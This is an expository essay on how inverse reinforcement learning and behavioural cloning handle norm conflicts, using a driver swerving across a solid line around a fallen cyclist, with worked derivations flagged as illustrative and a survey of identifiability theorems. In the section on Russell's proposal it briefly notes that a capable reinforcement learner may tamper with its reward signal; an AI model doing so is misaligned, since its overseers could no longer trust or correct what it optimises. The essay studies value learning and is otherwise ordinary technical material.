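# Norm conflicts in learning from demonstration: when the right action breaks a norm

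## Norms, conflicts between them, and learning from demonstration

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of people or other agents doing a task. It suits tasks such as driving, which people find easier to demonstrate than to describe. Most of the recorded behavior follows rules. Drivers keep to their lane and stop at red lights, and they usually have no reason to do otherwise. Occasionally, though, the right action breaks a rule, and a system trained on ordinary driving may not have learned to take it.

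A car is traveling on a two-lane road with a solid center line when a cyclist falls in front of it, too close for the car to brake in time. There is a wall on the near side, and the oncoming lane is empty. The car can avoid hitting the cyclist only by swerving across the line, which the traffic rules forbid. Most drivers would try to swerve, and hardly anyone would blame them.

### Norms and norm conflicts

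A norm is a legal, moral or social rule about what an agent should or should not do. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines it more tightly as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others do too. This demand separates norms from habits. Putting milk in coffee is a habit because nobody insists that others do it, whereas people do insist that others queue. Values such as fairness are broader and cover many actions in many settings, while norms are local. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. Norms also vary in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and even forbidden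 actions differ. People care far more about the prohibition on running someone over than the one on crossing a solid line.

A norm conflict is a situation in which no available course of action satisfies every norm that applies. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, turn this into a test. Call the norms N₁ to Nₙ, and call a way of acting π. For each π, work out the probability that the resulting behaviour satisfies all the norms together. There is a conflict when even the best π scores zero:

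max over π of Pr(N₁ and N₂ and … and Nₙ | π) = 0

In the cyclist case, staying in lane breaks one norm and swerving breaks the other, so both score zero. An agent instructed only to maximise its chance of keeping every norm then has no basis for choosing, because every way of acting ties for best. An earlier paper, *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), expresses the same idea in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, as two things that are each obligatory but not possible together. In the standard form of that logic, a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory, a result logicians call normative explosion.

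The test finds a conflict only when every action has zero probability of keeping all the norms, but in practice a nearly certain violation deserves the same treatment as a certain one. Suppose the brakes have a one in a hundred chance of stopping the car in time. Braking in lane now keeps both norms with probability 0.01, while swerving still keeps both with probability 0. The definition no longer counts this as a conflict, and an agent that maximises its chance of keeping every norm will brake, hitting the cyclist 99 times in 100. The planning method in the 2018 paper avoids this result because it minimises an expected cost of violations instead.

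Conflicts also arise outside driving. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, mention using a fire hydrant in a severe drought, when putting out a fire may break emergency limits on water use. Kasenberg and Scheutz think conflicts are closer to the rule than the exception in everyday life. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and any count would depend on how the norms are written.

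The cyclist case shows this. Suppose the traffic code said that drivers may not cross a solid line except to avoid a collision. The swerve would then comply with the code, and there would be no conflict. The conflict exists when the rule has no such exception or when the machine has learned the rule without it, since the machine has the same rule in both cases.

It is also easy to mistake an obstacle for a norm conflict. Suppose the same car is behind a slow tractor, and its passenger is late for a train. Crossing the solid line would save five minutes. The rule against crossing is an obstacle for the passenger, but there is no conflict, because the car can stay behind the tractor without breaking any norm.

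Breaking a rule can create new duties. A car that has swerved should return to its own side, and its driver should stop and see whether the cyclist needs help. Philosophers call these duties contrary-to-duty obligations. They apply once a norm has been violated, whereas in a norm conflict the agent must still decide which norm to violate.

### The car as a Markov decision process

Most research on learning from demonstration models step-by-step action as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. For the car, a state records its position and speed, where the cyclist is lying, and which side of the line the wheels are on. The actions include holding straight, braking and steering left. On a wet road, steering left might clear the cyclist 95% of the time and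 end in a skid the other 5%. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. If the policy is random, it assigns each action a probability. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is another agent's recorded trajectory. For example, dashcam footage of a commute can serve as a demonstration once software has converted it into states and actions. A conflict demonstration is one recorded in a norm conflict, such as when the driver swerves around a fallen cyclist, so it shows which norm the driver gave up.

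What the MDP still lacks is a purpose. The standard way to supply one is a reward, a number attached to each state. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the reward from features, which are measurable facts about a state:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ₁ might be 1 if the car has just hit a person and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ might be 1 if the car is over a solid line. The weights w fix how much each feature matters. A policy's value is the reward it can expect to collect over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

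R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

If γ is 0.9 and being over the line has a weight of −1, a crossing two steps ahead counts for −0.81 now. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for the optimal policy, which is the one with the highest value.

Choosing the weights is the hard part. Abbeel and Ng say that although they can drive competently, they do not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well. Engineers often adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. A system can instead learn them from demonstrations.

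### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

The direct approach, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions. It splits the recordings into pairs, each made up of a state and the action the driver took in it. The policy is a function π with adjustable parameters, now usually a neural network, that takes in a state and returns a probability for every action. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the sum of log π(a|s) over all the recorded pairs, which makes the drivers' actions likely under the policy and produces a policy that is ready to run.

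Behavioural cloning needs no reward or transition probabilities, so it takes little computation, but it doesn't identify what the driver was trying to achieve. In one of their experiments, Abbeel and Ng compared their method with a very crude version of it, which repeated the expert's action in states where it had seen the expert before and acted at random everywhere else. A neural network does better because it treats similar states alike, but it still learns only from the recorded actions.

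*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The usual inputs are the demonstrations, the MDP without its reward, and a list of features. When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the output is the weights. A second stage then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward to get a policy.

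Inferring a reward first is worthwhile because the reward can carry over to situations that the recordings never covered. If a car had learned that hitting a person is terrible and crossing a line is a small matter, it could work out what to do about the cyclist even though no driver in its data had ever met one. This is the main reason to hope that IRL could cope with norm conflicts when copying cannot.

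Abbeel and Ng's algorithm shows how the inference can go. For any policy, one can compute how much of each feature it accumulates on average, with discounting. Its value is then the weights times those averages. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a small number ε, stop.
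4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

When the loop ends, some mixture of the collected policies has feature averages within ε of the expert's. Its value is therefore within ε of the expert's under any weights of bounded size, including the true ones. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. This hardly matters for everyday driving, but it matters more for the cyclist case because the guarantee is about an average, which a rare emergency barely changes.

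In IRL, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every policy optimal. Many less trivial rewards also fit, so an IRL method needs a principle for choosing among them. One such principle is to choose the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This works poorly when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because there may then be no reward that makes the behaviour better than every alternative.

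### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with both problems by treating the demonstrator as noisy. Write τ for a trajectory and φ(τ) for its feature counts, which are the features added up along the way. The probability that the demonstrator produces τ is

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability grows exponentially with the reward. A driver who makes mistakes is no embarrassment to this model, since poor trajectories are merely improbable.

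The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over trajectories match the demonstrator's average feature counts. The principle is to choose the most spread-out one, which adds no preference beyond those the counts require. That distribution has the exponential form.

Suppose only two trajectories are possible in the cyclist case. Staying in lane counts as one hit, and swerving counts as one line crossing. With a weight of −5 on hitting a person and −1 on crossing the line, swerving is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as staying, a probability of 98%. If the weights are swapped, the probability falls to 2%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two weights, so learning the right choice depends on whether the demonstrations contain enough information to determine that difference.

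To learn the weights, the algorithm starts with a guess at w and computes the expected feature counts under the model. It subtracts these from the average counts in the demonstrations and moves each weight in the direction of its difference. If real drivers cross solid lines less often than the model predicts, the weight on crossing falls, and the model then predicts fewer crossings. The algorithm stops when the counts agree. Listing every trajectory would take far too long, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts with one pass backwards through the MDP and one pass forwards.

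They tried the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network became an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each stretch of road, and 22 features described each route, including its miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. The researchers then gave the model the start and end of trips it had not seen. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. These gains are useful but modest, and they concern drivers' preferences among roads. None of the 22 features recorded whether a driver had broken a rule. If one had, the formula would have included violations as another weighted count, like the left turns.

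The formula is exact only when each action has a certain outcome. For an MDP with random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the formula by the transition probabilities and assume that randomness has little effect on how people behave. That assumption is doubtful for someone driving on a wet road. A later version, maximum causal entropy, lets each choice depend only on what the agent could have observed by then. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

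### The proposal to teach machines human values

IRL began as a technical problem. In 2015 and 2016 Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put it forward as a way for machines to learn what people care about. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which AI Magazine had printed the year before, gives the fullest argument, mostly by elimination. Writing out human preferences by hand looks impractical for a machine that acts across many domains. Encoding the law would not be enough even if someone could do it, because lawmakers assume that people with common background values will apply the law flexibly, case by case. For example, a car that followed the solid-line rule literally would hit the cyclist. With plain reinforcement learning, a capable system may learn to tamper with its reward signal. That left methods by which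 a system acquires values as it runs, and the article says that IRL "may offer a viable approach".

Russell was more direct in public. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he called IRL one way a machine could get an approximation of human values. His example was a household robot that watches its owner grind beans and steam milk every morning and infers that coffee matters to people. In an essay for Edge, he added that home robots and self-driving cars would need a good deal of the human value system quite soon, and that films, books and direct observation hold plenty of evidence about it. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he gave three design principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out unsure what they are, and it learns about them from human choices.

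Russell did not present any of this as easy. People are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions are imperfect evidence of their values, and they disagree with one another. When Quanta Magazine's interviewer raised such disagreements, Russell suggested that machines might do nothing where values conflict, but immediately added that this could be difficult. He was talking about differences between people, but the difficulty is even clearer in a norm conflict, because the car will hit the cyclist if it does nothing.

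*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) identifies two flaws in the simple version of the plan. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that adopts its owner's reward as its own will want coffee for itself, when it should want its owner to have some. The second is harder. IRL assumes that the demonstrator performs the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching, and this is often a poor way to teach. The paper recasts the problem as a game in which the person and the robot are both scored by the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person then has a reason to give up some reward on one action to show the robot something. This could be an advantage for teaching norm conflicts. Commuters have no reason to stage an emergency, but an instructor might do so on a test track, with a dummy as the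 cyclist, to show which norm gives way.

Arnold and colleagues objected to the proposal in 2017, arguing that IRL was an ethically inadequate basis for value alignment and that a machine needs to represent its norms explicitly.

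## Why demonstrations of rule-following give no reason to break a rule

Part of that objection is that a machine that learns from recordings of drivers has data only on the situations they met, few of which were norm conflicts. We can use the maximum-entropy model to calculate what a machine can learn about the swerve from such recordings. This depends on which mistakes the drivers could have made and how often they made them.

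### A worked derivation with two features

This is a worked derivation with made-up numbers, not a published result. It starts from the training rule of Ziebart and colleagues, which moves each weight in the direction of its slope:

slope for a feature = (its average count in the demonstrations) − (the average count the model expects)

In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) learn penalties for broken rules using the same slope with its sign reversed, so nearly the same results hold for their method.

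Take two features, "crosses line" and "hits person", whose weights both start at zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each recording be a single choice between obeying a norm and breaking it. If drivers break the norm with probability p, its weight settles at

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

because at that value the model breaks the norm exactly as often as they do. In the cyclist case, staying in lane counts as one hit and swerving as one crossing, so

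P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(w_person − w_line))

This is the model's probability for a driver like those in the recordings. A car that plans with the learned reward takes the option with the higher weight, without any randomness.

### Recordings with nobody to hit

Suppose all the recordings come from an empty road with a solid line, and the drivers drift across it in 1% of their choices. The weight on crossing converges to about −4.6.

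Nobody was on the road, so the recorded count of people hit is zero. The model's expected count is also zero, whatever the weights are, because no trajectory on this road hits a person. The slope is therefore 0 − 0, and the weight on hitting a person stays at zero, however much more of the same driving is recorded.

When the car is behind the fallen cyclist, swerving scores −4.6 and hitting the cyclist scores 0, because the learned reward penalizes crossing the line but not hitting people. The model therefore gives the swerve a 1% chance, and a car that plans with this reward never swerves.

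An engineer could prevent this by setting the initial weight on hitting a person to −10. The car would then swerve, but the recordings would not have contributed to that decision.

### Recordings in which drivers could always brake

Real recordings do include pedestrians. Suppose they sometimes step into the road, but always far enough ahead for the driver to stop. Every driver brakes, and no driver crosses the line.

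Both recorded counts are now zero, but the model still assigns each violation some probability, so both slopes are negative and both weights fall. They keep falling because no finite weight makes the probability of a violation zero. Weights of −10 on crossing and −20 on hitting a person fit these recordings almost perfectly, and so do weights of −20 and −10, but the first pair makes the car swerve and the second makes it hit the cyclist.

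Something other than the recordings has to determine the weights, usually a regulariser, which is a term in the training objective that penalises large weights. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for sampling error in the feature counts amounts to adding an l1 regulariser, whose penalty is proportional to the size of each weight, and that their own training procedure has a similar effect.

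Suppose the regulariser has strength 1 for both weights. Each weight then stops falling when the model's expected number of violations of that norm across the whole dataset reaches one. If the recordings contain 1,000 chances to cross the line and 10 chances to hit someone, the model crosses at 0.1% of its chances and hits at 10%. The corresponding weights are −6.9 and −2.2, so crossing the line counts as about three times as bad as hitting a person. When the car must do one or the other, the chance that it swerves across the line is 0.9%. This happens only because drivers pass lines more often than they pass pedestrians. With equal numbers of chances, the two weights would be equal and the car would have no preference.

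Some methods also infer that an action is prohibited if nobody took it, but that would forbid both options and leave the conflict unresolved.

### Recordings that contain mistakes

Imperfect drivers are more informative. Suppose they drift over the line in 1% of their choices and hit someone in 0.1% of the choices where they could. The learned weights are then −4.6 for crossing the line and −6.9 for hitting someone. When a driver must do one or the other, the predicted chance of swerving over the line is 91%. A car that plans with this reward always swerves, because swerving has the higher reward, even though no driver in the recordings faced this conflict.

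This is the right action, but the reasoning behind it is poor. The weights come from how often drivers slip, so their ratio measures carelessness, not moral judgement. Suppose the road authority cuts rumble strips along the center line, and drifting falls to 0.01% of choices while everyone's opinion of cyclists stays the same. The weight on crossing drops to −9.2, the chance of a swerve drops to 9%, and the planning car now hits the cyclist.

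The calculation assumes that people make a mistake exponentially less often the worse it is. Gleave and Toyer consider it important to treat poor actions as random mistakes when modelling people, who often fall short of the best action in complex tasks. Doing so also lets the method infer how bad a mistake is from how often people make it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show this for a related kind of data, in which people compare pairs of trajectories. If people's errors follow the exponential form, researchers can infer from the comparisons how much better one trajectory is than another, whereas from error-free comparisons they can infer only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of error would not provide this extra information.

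In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give a more everyday example of a mistake that looks like a goal. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them, an IRL system working from their key-presses might infer that they intend to keep resetting them.

### A recording of one driver who swerves

Suppose the recordings from the empty road also include a single conflict demonstration, in which a driver comes upon a fallen cyclist and swerves across the line. The model had given the swerve a 1% chance, so the slope is +0.99 for the weight on crossing and −0.99 for the weight on hitting a person. The two weights start to move towards each other.

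The two weights move by different amounts. The weight on crossing must still fit the 1% rate in the recordings from the empty road, so it ends up back at −4.6, while the weight on hitting a person falls well below it. In the model, the person in the road fully accounts for the swerve, and the penalty for crossing the line elsewhere is unchanged. One demonstration therefore shows which weight is larger but not by how much, because any sufficiently large gap fits.

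A regulariser can also cancel the effect of a single recording. At strength 1, it keeps the weight on hitting a person at zero, because a single demonstration can never produce a slope steeper than 1. With ten such recordings, the chance of a swerve is 90%. Whether real driving datasets contain that many would need to be checked. Asking people which of the two outcomes is worse would supply the same comparison without requiring an accident.

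### When drivers have a reason that the features leave out

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose 5% of drivers cross the line on a certain kind of road, always to get around a parked van. If no feature records parked vans, the weight rises from −4.6 to −2.9.

Because the model has only one weight for crossing the solid line, it now expects drivers to cross on blind bends as often as they cross for vans. The change in weight also affects the car stuck behind the tractor, whose passenger is late for a train. If saving five minutes is worth 4, the car stays put with a weight of −4.6 but overtakes across the solid line with a weight of −2.9.

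Adding the feature "crosses line while the lane is blocked" separates the two kinds of crossing, but somebody has to think of it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model travel decisions, describes the general problem that when the state leaves something out, the learned reward can encode people's beliefs and constraints as preferences. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that turns out to be closed. An IRL system built on the assumption that the person knew this would infer that they wanted a walk.

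Checking the model's predictions may not expose the error. In another of their examples, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boredom correctly predicts their behavior on 99% of the days. The driving model that gives no weight to people is even more accurate, because that weight doesn't affect any predictions on an empty road.

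### What copying does in a state it never saw

Behavioural cloning has no weights to get wrong, but it has a more basic difficulty. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write down the simplest way to estimate a demonstrator's policy:

π(a|s) = (times the demonstrator took action a in state s) / (times the demonstrator was in state s)

If no driver ever met the fallen cyclist, this is 0/0.

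A neural network will still return a probability for each action. The training objective doesn't constrain these probabilities, because it sums log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs, and none of those pairs involves the cyclist. Two networks that agree on every recorded state get the same score even if one swerves and the other drives straight on.

The network's action depends on which recorded scenes it treats as similar to the current one. A road with a solid line and a wall resembles thousands of scenes in which the driver held the wheel straight. The network may also have learned to brake for obstacles, which would help somewhat, but here the car cannot stop in time. The recordings give it little basis for swerving, since hardly anyone in them crossed a solid line. A recording of one swerve would help in scenes that closely resemble it.

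### Unobserved states and the shoplifter

Arnold and colleagues made the argument from unobserved states informally. An ordinary reinforcement learner can only discover what is good or bad by trying things, which is unacceptable when it needs to learn not to stab people. IRL avoids these experiments by watching others, but the machine can't control which situations it sees, so it may never learn the right action in whole regions of the state space. They add that this is why people have norms. People can learn what to do from a norm against stabbing without having to see or commit a stabbing.

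They also argue that a machine that had seen the right action in every state would still have learned only what to do, not why. In the rumble strip example, a car that swerves because drivers are clumsy at staying within the lines will stop swerving once they become less clumsy, whereas a car that swerves to protect the cyclist will keep swerving.

The second argument is about demonstrators who behave badly. In an imaginary domain called ShopWorld, an agent with $50 is in a shop where a trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent. The agent can pick up the trinket, put it down, buy it or leave. Each step in the shop carries a penalty of 0.1. If the agent leaves with the trinket without paying, there is a small chance that it gets caught and receives a penalty of 100.

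If we ignore the small time penalty, buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30. Stealing is worth 60 − 100q, where q is the chance of getting caught, so it is better when q is below 30%. An ordinary reinforcement learner will then learn to steal. Arnold and colleagues conclude that an IRL system watching such agents "will surely learn to shoplift as well". They argue this from the set-up and do not report training such a system.

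The conclusion is sound, but IRL worked correctly here by inferring the reward of a thief. Arnold and colleagues accept that the problem affects all moral learning by observation, and add that IRL's opacity makes the machine harder to correct afterwards, for instance by talking to it. Norm conflicts are hard to learn from because a recorded violation has several possible explanations. The driver who crossed the line may have been protecting a cyclist, careless, or in a hurry. The recording shows the same crossing in each case unless the features capture the difference.

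Good behaviour is ambiguous too. If the chance of getting caught rises to 40%, stealing is worth only 20, so the unscrupulous agent pays, and a recording of it looks just like a recording of an honest customer. In a shop where the chance is 5%, only the unscrupulous agent would steal.

### The reply that rewards generalise

The usual answer to arguments about unobserved states is that IRL is meant to generalise to them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies and probably only needs extending to any new states. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes a similar claim, that learned rewards have guided self-driving vehicles in unseen environments. Arnold and colleagues themselves say that IRL is "rightfully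 admired" for this ability.

The reply is correct when the drivers make mistakes. Although no driver in those recordings met a conflict between norms, the car has a weight for each norm and can compare the weights when it meets a conflict, which it could not do by copying the drivers.

The method works best when the recordings include a conflict demonstration. If the designer used the feature "hits person", the car also learns from a swerve around a cyclist what to do about a child on foot. It learns nothing about the child if cyclists and pedestrians have separate features. How widely the car can apply what it learns therefore depends on how the designer divided up the features beforehand.

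The reply is only half right when the recorded drivers could always brake, because although the car does have a weight for each norm, the relative sizes of those weights come from the regulariser and from how often drivers had the chance to break each norm. The reply fails when the recordings had nobody to hit. It assumes that the reward only needs extending to states with a person in the road, but how to extend it is exactly what the car needs to know, and the recordings don't contain that information.

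Bayesian IRL, which Gleave and Toyer describe as the main alternative, keeps a probability distribution over all the rewards that fit. A car using it would at least represent its uncertainty about the weight on hitting people, but that alone would not make it swerve. If the prior for that weight is centered on zero, hitting the cyclist has an expected score of 0 and crossing about −4.6, so the car stays in lane unless it can ask someone or its designer chose a more pessimistic prior. Gleave and Toyer add that the method is difficult to scale and that researchers had shown it working only in fairly simple environments.

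There is also a formal reason not to expect too much from switching to rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when each action has only one possible outcome, maximum-entropy IRL gives the same answer as fitting a policy directly to the recorded actions, provided the candidate policies are exactly those that some candidate reward would produce. So IRL extracts no extra information from the recordings, and any advantage comes from assuming that a reward of a certain form produced the behaviour and from knowing the transitions.

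### Identifiability theorems

Researchers have proved general versions of these results in work on identifiability. A reward is identifiable if unlimited demonstrations would single it out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why rewards usually aren't identifiable. If two rewards lead to the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, no method can tell them apart from the data alone.

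Skalse and colleagues work out which rewards remain consistent with the demonstrations. If the demonstrator errs in the maximum-entropy way, even unlimited demonstrations leave the reward completely unconstrained on transitions that nobody could reach in the recorded environment, as with the empty road. If the demonstrator never errs, the reward is also almost unconstrained in states that the demonstrator could have reached but avoided. It only has to be low enough that entering those states is not attractive. For the drivers who always brake, we can therefore infer that hitting a pedestrian is worse than stopping, but not how much worse.

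These theorems allow any reward at all. Limiting the reward to a short list of weighted features removes this ambiguity only in some cases, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove exactly which. Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ along certain directions, which don't depend on the true weights. On the empty road, the weight on hitting a person is one of these directions. Their main result is that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, but their measure of error ignores these directions.

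Cyclists do fall on real roads, so unlimited recordings would eventually include some falls, but the same mathematics implies that learning from them would be slow. In their measure, an error in a weight counts in proportion to how often the demonstrator faces a choice that the weight affects. If such a choice arises in one recording in a million, learning that weight to a given accuracy takes very roughly a million times as many recordings as learning a weight that affects choices in every recording.

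Seeing a demonstrator under different conditions narrows down the reward more than seeing further demonstrations under the same ones. Cao and colleagues show that even complete knowledge of one policy leaves one number per state undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, and the policy fixes only n(k − 1) of them. But if the same demonstrator acts in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, the reward is determined up to a constant. Similarly, a second shop with fewer guards would distinguish the honest customer from the thief.

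Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, test how much features help identify a reward. One example is a 400-state model of a firm deciding how much to invest. They could not identify an unrestricted reward from watching the firm under two levels of economic uncertainty, but they could recover the reward exactly once they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known features. This supports the reply. However, the theorem behind it requires that no feature be a combination of the others or zero throughout, and "hits person" is zero throughout the recordings from the empty road.

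They also find the exact condition for transfer to a new environment. A reward learned from demonstrations in two environments is guaranteed to work in a third if and only if demonstrations in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. In a simulated grid with wind, the reward could never be identified, but any reward that fitted four demonstrators, each in a different wind, was good enough for every other wind. The cyclist case fails the condition whenever a demonstration of the conflict would narrow down the reward further, as it would after recordings from an empty road or of drivers who always brake.

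A similar limit appears in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026), which studies a simpler kind of control problem, with linear motion and quadratic costs. Anything consistent with the observations correctly predicts the expert's next action in every state that is a weighted combination of observed states, with weights adding up to one. If one coordinate of the state records whether a person is in the road, and it is zero in every observed state, it is zero in all these combinations too. For other states, there is generally only a bound on the error, although the guarantee covers every state if only the linear part of the objective is unknown.

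Some of the theorems reach stronger negative results than the cyclist case requires. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result. Suppose steering left clears the cyclist 95% of the time and ends in a skid the other 5%. A learner can infer only the average reward of steering left from the demonstrations. If that average is 0, clearing the cyclist could be worth 1 and skidding −19, or clearing could be worth −1 and skidding 19. On ice, where each outcome happens half the time, steering left would then be worth −9 or 9. But this ambiguity requires a reward that can depend freely on the state an action leads to. Using a fixed list of features with shared weights rules much of it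 out.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), gives an example where two demonstrators in different environments would in theory be enough to identify the reward. In practice, a learner finds a reward under which both demonstrators are only approximately optimal, and in the example such a reward leads to very poor behaviour in a third environment.

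The most encouraging result is for learners that can choose the environments in which they watch the demonstrator. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the learner can set the transitions freely, a small number of experiments recovers as much of the reward as any amount of behaviour could. They also consider the more realistic case where the learner must choose from a fixed set of environments, and picking the most informative one each time is close to the best possible strategy. For a car, one useful environment would be a test track on which the driver cannot brake in time.

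## What one reward function can and cannot express about several norms

If the recordings include enough norm conflicts to determine every weight, ordinary IRL handles each conflict by adding up penalties. Each violation subtracts its weight from the reward, and the car takes the course of action with the smallest total penalty.

If each norm has its own feature, an engineer can at least see from the weights how much each norm counts. Many IRL methods instead learn a single number for each state, which loses that information. The state "over the line, cyclist unhurt" might get −1 and "in lane, cyclist hit" might get −5. A driver who cared only about the car's bodywork could produce the same two numbers, because a dent costs more than a scuffed tire. An engineer therefore can't tell from the numbers which norm the driver gave up, why, or whether there was a norm at all.

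Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove limits on what a single Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, can express. Suppose an agent has a separate reward for each norm and a rule for ranking policies by how well they do on all of them. If any single Markovian reward reproduces that ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Apart from a few degenerate cases, a single Markovian reward therefore cannot rank policies by the norm they satisfy least, or by how many norms they satisfy to a set standard.

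A single reward function also cannot give one norm strict priority over another. Suppose a driver should cross any number of lane lines if doing so makes people safer, and an engineer tries to capture this by weighting hitting a person 10,000 times as heavily as crossing a line. A swerve that lowers the chance of hitting someone by 1 in 20,000 is then worth only half a crossing, so the car stays in its lane. With a larger weight, the same problem occurs at smaller risks.

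These limits apply to ranking all policies. Skalse and Abate find that for any policy that takes one definite action in each state, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal, so there is always a reward that produces the swerve. They care about the full ranking because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, and the reward then has to rank the best of several flawed policies highest.

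### A corridor between two rooms

Some norms cannot be satisfied by any policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Arnold and colleagues prove this with a three-state MDP written in logical symbols, which can be pictured as a robot moving between a left room and a right room through a corridor. One norm requires a robot that has been in the left room to enter the corridor and then the right room. The other requires a robot that has been in the right room to enter the corridor and then not return to the right room. The corridor has no other exits, so the robot satisfies both norms by going back and forth between the rooms.

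In the corridor, the correct action depends on which room the robot has just left, but the state records only that it is in the corridor. By a standard theorem, every Markovian reward has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Here, such a policy always turns left in the corridor or always turns right. A reward under which both exits are equally good makes shuttling between the rooms optimal, but it makes every other pattern optimal too, including never visiting the room on the right.

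Arnold and colleagues say that such a policy fails half the time, which is correct if one compares its fixed action with the demonstrator's action on each visit to the corridor. The robot does worse when it runs the policy itself. If it always turns right, it keeps the norms on its first trip from the left room but breaks one on every later visit, and if it always turns left, it breaks one every time.

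A memoryless robot can get down to half by choosing at random. Suppose it turns right with probability x. In the long run it also arrives from the right room with probability x, so its chance of breaking a norm on each visit is

x² + (1 − x)²

This is lowest when x is ½, where it equals ½.

The example shows a limit on memory but not yet a norm conflict, because a robot that remembered which room it had just left would always follow both norms.

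Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that this problem also arises outside corridors. One of their tasks is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, and any direction is allowed. Four policies are acceptable, but no Markovian reward ranks exactly those four above all others, because it scores the choice in each state separately and cannot make one choice depend on another. A social norm such as "pick a side of the path and keep to it" has the same form. The researchers also drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets could not be expressed by any Markovian reward.

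### Norms that depend on earlier events

Memory matters for norm conflicts because an earlier event often brings a norm into force. Suppose a carer has promised to bring a patient's medicine at noon, but at noon another patient falls and the carer goes to help. If the state leaves out the promise, the recording shows the carer responding to the fall but not breaking a promise, and the learner cannot recognize that the demonstration involves a norm conflict.

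Duties that follow a violation pose the same difficulty. A few seconds after a swerve, the cyclist who may need help is behind the car. Unless the state includes a record of what happened, it looks the same as it would on any other empty road.

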